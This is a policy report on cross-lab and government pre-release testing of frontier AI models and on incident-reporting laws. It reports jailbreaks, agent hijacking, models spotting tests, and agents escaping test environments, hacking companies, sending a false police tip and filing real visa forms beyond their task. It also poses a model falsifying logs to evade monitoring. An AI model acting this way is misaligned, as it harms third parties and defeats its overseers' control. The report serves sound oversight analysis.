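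The results for o4-mini are the best argument for having a rival run its own tests. The model was among the most robust on OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark, yet Anthropic's simulated users got dangerous help from it with little effort. These results are compatible because OpenAI had disguised its forbidden questions, while Anthropic often gave the model a permissive system message and then had a user ask directly. A company that had run only OpenAI's benchmark would have been overconfident in the model.

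### Why the results are not a ranking

VentureBeat reported that the companies thought testing each other's models could help businesses choose between them, but the 2025 results are a poor guide for that choice. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's.

Many of OpenAI's tests put its own models at a disadvantage. Its human testers had found the prompts for the system-message test by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then tried the same prompts on Claude. It had developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be difficult for ChatGPT. Claude might have other weaknesses that OpenAI had not looked for.

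OpenAI's models also support a developer message, an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutor test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so a business that used it could expect better results than those in the main comparison.

Anthropic's methods may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models, because most of its tests didn't connect to them the way OpenAI recommends. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* acknowledges that Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the test conversations. Claude was therefore judging its own performance as well as its competitors'. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by having another company's model score the same conversations.

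The models sometimes identified the scenarios as possible tests. In the scenario with the restricted tool, Opus 4 wrote that it might be facing "a test of decision-making under pressure". o3 flagged an impossible programming task as a possible trap. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave worse in real use, and neither company could say how much this affected its results.

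The exercise also came too late to influence the release of the models tested. According to SQ Magazine, both companies tested models that customers were already using, before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 launched. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would give a competitor advance knowledge of a product, which also raises antitrust questions.

### What the companies learned

OpenAI said Anthropic's tests had identified several areas for improvement, generally ones it was already working on. It did not name any serious flaw that it had learned about only from Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have benefited mainly from outside confirmation and some unfamiliar test topics. Anthropic had tested for whistleblowing, for example, and had categories called "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior", which OpenAI described as less conventional than its own priorities.

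OpenAI also concluded that reasoning models tended to perform best. This fits o3 but not o4-mini, another reasoning model, which was one of the three models that readily helped with misuse. OpenAI's own scheming tests showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models either.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests ended and before the results came out. It said the model was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, and credited part of the improvement on misuse to a new training method called Safe Completions. It did not attribute any of the improvements to Anthropic's findings. There is no public example of either company changing a model because of the exercise.

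OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted more standardized software for them. It said that government institutes such as AISI and CAISI were particularly valuable for this. Anthropic emphasized publishing its test materials so that people could evaluate models without a special agreement between developers. It later released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

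### Letting a competitor test a model

A company that lets a rival test its model shows that rival in detail where the model fails. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the rival also collects the model's answers, which it could use for distillation. But testing can require far less data than distillation. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used about 1,200 prompts, while the distillation campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges. A limit on the number of requests could allow many safety tests and prevent distillation on that scale, but it would not hide the model's weaknesses.

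Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the two companies gave each other temporary API access with relaxed filters, and that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a disagreement over its terms of use. Both companies said this had nothing to do with the safety tests. SQ Magazine also reported that Anthropic had restricted access because of violations of its terms. Even if the dispute was purely commercial, it exposed a weakness of voluntary testing, since a company can withdraw a rival's access at any time and for reasons unrelated to safety.

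### No published successor

As of early December 2026, no developer has published a second exercise in which rivals test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies discussed one. The talks took place before the 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to Ehsan, the companies were drafting contracts when they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". He suggests that lawyers may have worried about trade secrets and about the written record that a rival's warning would create. He was writing for investors and cites nobody involved in the negotiations, so his explanation is a plausible guess.

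Elon Musk has since argued for a much broader arrangement. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. On September 15 he said that companies should let competitors test their models before release instead of assessing the models themselves. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Musk thinks companies could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

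Musk's plan would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, which covered only released models. He argues that competitors would warn others if they found a problem, and they do have a motive to look hard. But they also have a motive to exaggerate, because a warning could delay a rival's launch. Companies that test each other repeatedly could also do so leniently and expect the same in return. Publishing as much of the tests and results as is safe would make either abuse easier to detect.

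Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. The cooperation has not produced any published cross-tests.

Developers can still test rivals' released models on their own. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to look for serious misbehavior by AI agents. It tested at least 14 models, eight of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic described this as its own research, not an exchange. Such testing can include models from developers outside the Forum and doesn't require negotiating a contract. But a company working alone can't count on its rivals to relax their safeguards or give it access to unreleased models.

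OpenAI has meanwhile turned to outsiders that don't sell competing models. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four independent assessors (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). One of them is Apollo Research, which helped design the scheming tests of 2025. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the arrangement falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team will still see stages of development that Anthropic's testers could not in 2025, but OpenAI's competitors will learn only what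 Apollo or OpenAI chooses to share.

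## Government testing of models before release

Pre-deployment access means a developer lets an outside body test a model before its public release. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States do most of this testing. Developers have given access to government institutes more readily than to rivals because an institute can test a model without using what it learns to sell a competing product.

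### From agreement to publication

Testing starts with an agreement. CAISI announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements provided for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

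The developer then gives testers a version of the model that is seldom exactly what customers will get. It may be unfinished, like the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that AISI examined in autumn 2025. Developers also frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Removing the safeguards lets testers see what the model could tell someone who had found a working jailbreak or stolen the weights, whereas asking a model with safeguards for help with a weapon mainly shows how well it refuses.

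Testing safeguards requires a different kind of access from testing the model itself. CyberScoop reported that in summer 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, internal policy guidance, and access to the models it uses to monitor safety. With this material, testers can look for weaknesses in the safeguards instead of guessing at them from the outside.

The institutes' own engineers and scientists run the tests, with help from other agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The testing period is usually short. The institutes report their findings to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before launch, and later decide what to make public.

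Neither institute can block a release, even if its test results are alarming. AISI is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation, and CAISI's agreements give it no veto. Other parts of the US government can force a model off the market, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026 using export controls.

### The joint test of o1

The most fully described example is an early joint test by the two institutes, of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in late 2024. They gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on December 5, and published an overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on December 18.

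The institutes ran separate tests in three areas: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some tests were sets of questions, and another model usually graded the answers before a person checked them. In others, o1 worked as an agent with software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps. Scientific experts also watched the model work and probed its limits. The National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA helped with the American cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

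| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The American and British cyber tests gave opposite results for o1. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. The British test used different challenges, most of them private, and o1 came out behind. If OpenAI had seen only one of the reports, it would have formed a different impression of its model.

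The US institute found that o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks. The model did better when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, especially on DNA and protein sequencing. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Their goal was to compare o1's abilities with those of other models, and they did not say whether OpenAI should release o1.

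### New mandates and more developers

In 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in US policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. CAISI is now industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. Its agreements are also meant to help officials understand the international competition in AI, which has little to do with preventing accidents.

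Despite changing its name, AISI still studies whether models might escape human control. In April 2026, it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements let CAISI test models from xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but CAISI's announcements up to that date did not name Amazon or Meta, which are members. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Its director, Chris Fall, who announced the new agreements, left in July after three months in the job.

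The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on testing by November 2024. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI says it began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

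### Flaws found and fixed

In 2025, government researchers at CAISI tested an OpenAI agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. They combined software vulnerabilities with a known AI hijacking method, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do. This let them take over another user's agent about half the time, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*.

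A conventional security review might have found the software flaws but judged them less serious than they were, because the attack also depended on manipulating the model. CAISI had to develop test methods that covered both the software flaws and the manipulation of the model.

Between May and August 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. AISI and CAISI also tested Anthropic's defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says this work produced key findings that helped the company strengthen its tools against malicious use. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said the testing led to security improvements at both companies.

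The companies and the institutes benefit from reporting successes, and they chose which flaws to describe. Even so, the account of the hijacking case is more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has said about the benefits of testing each other's models. It includes the attack, its success rate and the time OpenAI took to fix the flaw.

Systems remained vulnerable after these repairs. In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, AISI concluded that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system it had examined, although the level of protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, even against the best-defended systems.

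### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, a cyber range modeled on a company network. AISI has built a series of such ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An earlier one, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

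The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of these took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

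AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer should not be able to do the same. A real company with alert defenders would also be a harder target, because no security team was watching the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

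The public learned which models had succeeded, how often and under what conditions, but got no comparison between companies because AISI had so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models later.

AISI also publishes findings that a developer would probably prefer to keep quiet. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. CAISI had stopped reporting on American companies' models by then, but in July it joined AISI in a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

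Testing can be dangerous, so a government that asks for models without safeguards also has to contain them. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed this, changed its security and published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

### The 30-day review

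The US government added a second route in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities exceed a set threshold. The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. According to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure. The order also rules out using its section on the framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

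An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump declined to sign a version of the order on May 21. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry.

On June 12, soon after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. The controls lasted 18 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the department for suspending access for all foreign nationals without tying its action to a particular forbidden use.

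On June 26, while those controls were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". CAISI ran additional safety tests during this preview, and OpenAI released the model generally after roughly two weeks. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a White House official denied having approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

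The GPT-5.6 review did not follow the sequence set out in the order. Partners were already using the model while CAISI ran its additional tests, and the agencies had not finished designing the framework. The episode shows that the government could persuade a leading developer to delay a general release, but outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

The White House completed the framework in early August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed at White House meetings, gives the fullest public account. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither phrase clearly. It requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, and assigns the review to officials from several parts of the administration. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to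 release as possible.

The framework excludes open models, although testing before release is more valuable for them than for closed models because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The White House also largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

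Even the companies that saw the final framework had to rely on memory, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph it. In September, industry sources told Axios that they still did not know how to start a review, who would see their models or exactly which models were covered. In a lawsuit over public records, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). Secrecy makes sense for the questions in a cyber benchmark, but it is much harder to justify for the procedure for submitting a model.

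The framework could also affect Britain. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. AISI still tested the Astra models with their safeguards off in late 2026, which suggests that OpenAI continued to cooperate with it in some form.

### What governments can offer in return

Developers have reasons besides goodwill to cooperate. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government resources that no private company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber and mass-casualty weapons, secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. Anthropic likewise values officials' knowledge of intelligence analysis and of how attackers are likely to operate.

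This knowledge matters most where a developer can't safely judge its own results. Suppose a model gives fluent advice about a pathogen. The company's biologists may not know whether one detail would remove a real obstacle for a weapons program. An official with a security clearance could recognize the problem and tell the company to block that kind of answer without explaining why. This secrecy also limits what engineers can learn. Under the June order, the government shares its classified cyber assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model crossed the threshold but not which tasks it solved.

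The government can also pass on warnings about ordinary software. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury that helps agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies find and fix flaws discovered by advanced models. It covers weaknesses in the software that models attack, so developers would still need another channel for weaknesses in the models themselves.

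An institute that tests models from several companies can compare them under the same conditions. It may notice that one safeguard stops an attack that another does not, or that a dangerous skill has appeared in models from three companies within a few months.

It is much less clear whether an institute may use what it found at one company to warn another. The June order makes access subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, with no explicit exception for warning other developers. CAISI says its agreements support information sharing, but didn't specify in its announcement whether this includes telling one developer about flaws in a competitor's models. Neither institute seems to have publicly described a case where it did this.

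The institutes could work around this problem. If AISI discovers a jailbreak in one company's model, it could try the same technique on a second company's model under its agreement with that company, then report the result without mentioning the first. This would work only if the first agreement let AISI reuse the technique. An institute could also publish a general method after companies have had time to respond, or describe a weakness without naming the affected model. Publication would reach developers that have no agreement with either institute, but it would also reach attackers. It would be simpler to add a clause to the agreements that explicitly allows confidential warnings about serious flaws. The clause would not have to let the institute reveal whose model had failed.

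### Models used only inside a company

A review before release is least useful for a model that is dangerous during development. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation for which OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off. The agent used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cyber tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A 30-day review just before launch could come too late to prevent either kind of accident.

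Some powerful models may never reach that review. Under the June order, the access period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it does not begin if the company plans no such release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Withholding the model protected customers, but a company can still use an unreleased model for its own programming and research.

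The order partly addresses earlier stages by letting developers ask the government whether a model still "under development" qualifies for review. CAISI has already tested models that remained unreleased, and in July 2026 AISI described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their models. Outside assessors are also beginning to work inside companies, though METR's review at Anthropic contained redactions. All of this depends on the developer's invitation.

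The administration has a practical reason to prefer testing nearly finished models. An early version can have faults that hide its abilities, as o1's did, and further training can make the results obsolete. But testing the final product does not assess the earlier version that a company's staff are about to connect to its internal systems. Just Security suggests that, after the Hugging Face breach, companies could reasonably see benefits in government evaluation at earlier stages. It would be sensible to test a model when a company first uses it internally with substantial access to its computers, and again before release.

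### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much companies have shared. OpenAI gave AISI safeguard prototypes, special tools and internal guidance that a law written a few years earlier would probably not have listed. A company under legal compulsion might supply only what the statute required and communicate through its lawyers. The parties can also revise voluntary agreements quickly when models change.

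Inconsistent testing is another reason for caution about compulsory approval. The institutes don't use standardized methods, and critics argue that their results therefore can't establish whether a model is safe, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between British and American testing. The conflicting cyber scores for o1 show how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. A pass mark would be hard to defend when two competent institutes rank the same model differently.

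A licensing power would also invite political abuse. The Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor launch. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but the risk would exist under any president who could make such decisions in secret.

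Events in June weaken the claim that the present system avoids these dangers. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. The Center for American Progress calls the review "voluntary" in name only, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), by the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, reaches a similar conclusion. These descriptions go a little too far, since no rule requires developers to seek permission. But companies now face much of the pressure of licensing without published standards or a clear way to appeal.

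Voluntary testing also leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the government may define covered models too narrowly, or that a review may be too short to find the risks. Competition adds pressure to shorten reviews, because a developer that offers 60 days of testing may lose customers to a rival that offers 30, even if both would prefer the longer period. A legal minimum for all developers would remove that disadvantage.

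In September 2026, 20 organizations asked Senate leaders to require independent evaluations of AI models, including before companies deploy them internally. They argued in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favors mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that a July bill from Senator Mark Warner would establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

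Other proposals fall between these positions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies supervised by the government certify developers that choose to take part. In exchange, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer confident that it could handle the lawsuits could still stay out. At the stricter end, *Governing AI R&D* (2025) defends requiring government approval for dangerous AI, but identifies the legal limits on how US agencies make rules as the largest obstacle.

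Congress could require developers to give an institute access to their most capable models for testing, including those used only internally, and to answer its findings in writing, while leaving the release decision with the company. That would close the main gaps without relying on today's tests to prove that a model is safe. If Congress also wanted the government to be able to block a release, it could write the criteria into law and let courts review each decision to block one, as the Center for American Progress proposes for restrictions on models. Capacity may be the harder problem, because a legal duty to submit models would accomplish little if CAISI, which is small and still lacks a permanent director, had too few people to test them.

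## Reporting incidents to governments and between governments

Developers can choose whether to let an institute test their models, but they have less choice about reporting incidents. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The American laws cover very few incidents in which nobody gets hurt, so they probably miss most of the escapes from test environments that caused alarm in 2026.

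### Three laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
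2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

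New York's RAISE Act uses almost exactly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the text of the act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to report until its investigation is complete.

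In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. High-risk AI systems fall under a separate duty, and the Commission's draft guidance on it also notes the duty for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

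Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, sets the deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to the company.

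| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
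| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
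| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but face no fine under these provisions if they don't. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

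In all three places, the developer is usually the first to judge whether an event counts as a reportable incident. California has two partial checks on that judgment. The public can also submit reports, and a developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks for telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

More states may create their own versions. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would instead "federalize" all three state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national duty would spare companies from filing under several rules, but it would be no improvement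 if Congress copied the states' definition of an incident.

### One escape under three laws

An invented example shows how narrow that definition is. On the morning of Monday, January 11, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that an unreleased model got out of its test environment overnight, reached the internet and read some public websites. They cut its connection that afternoon, and nobody is harmed.

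Under California's law, the first three kinds of incident all require harm, so only the fourth could apply. If the model used a network connection that someone had left open by mistake, it deceived nobody and the developer doesn't have to report anything. If the model falsified its activity logs to hide its exit from a monitoring system, the developer might have to report it by January 26, but only if the developer concluded that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer could reasonably decide that a model that only read public websites did not demonstrate this.

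New York would apply the same test, with a deadline of Thursday, January 14. However, its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Californian company that had kept the model entirely outside New York would not have to report to the state, even if the model had deceived its monitors.

The EU would probably not require a report either, because the escape caused none of the harms on its list. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would apply, and the report would be due by January 16. Even then, the developer might argue that the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't yet cover a model it has never put on the European market.

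In the simplest case, the developer could legally keep the incident to itself. Even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold.

The invented escape would probably count under federal guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance treats an attack directed by an outsider, for example through instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads, as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

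The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

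All of this is voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and it has asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for this. The states could give federal guidance some legal force. Both state laws let officials designate a federal guidance document as an alternative standard if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this alternative but didn't meet it would violate state law. But developers would choose it only if they preferred it to the state's narrower definition.

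The federal definition fits the problem better than the state laws do. An escape shows that a control failed, and the cause may be the same whether or not the model then harms anyone. If a law requires reports only after someone is injured, governments will receive them after the most useful time to act has passed.

### Deadlines and delays

Even a short reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Under any of the three laws, the time limit would have started only after Anthropic found out.

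Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Neither case seems to involve the kind of injury or deception that California requires, though in both a model acted outside the limits of its task. Better monitoring would have shortened these delays more than a stricter deadline would have.

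The Frontier Model Forum has a different concern about deadlines. It argues that a short one can produce unreliable reports if the authority expects a finished analysis of the cause. The state laws mostly avoid this problem because they require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and they let the developer amend its report later. EU reports must cover more, including the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, but the Code lets developers report in stages. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

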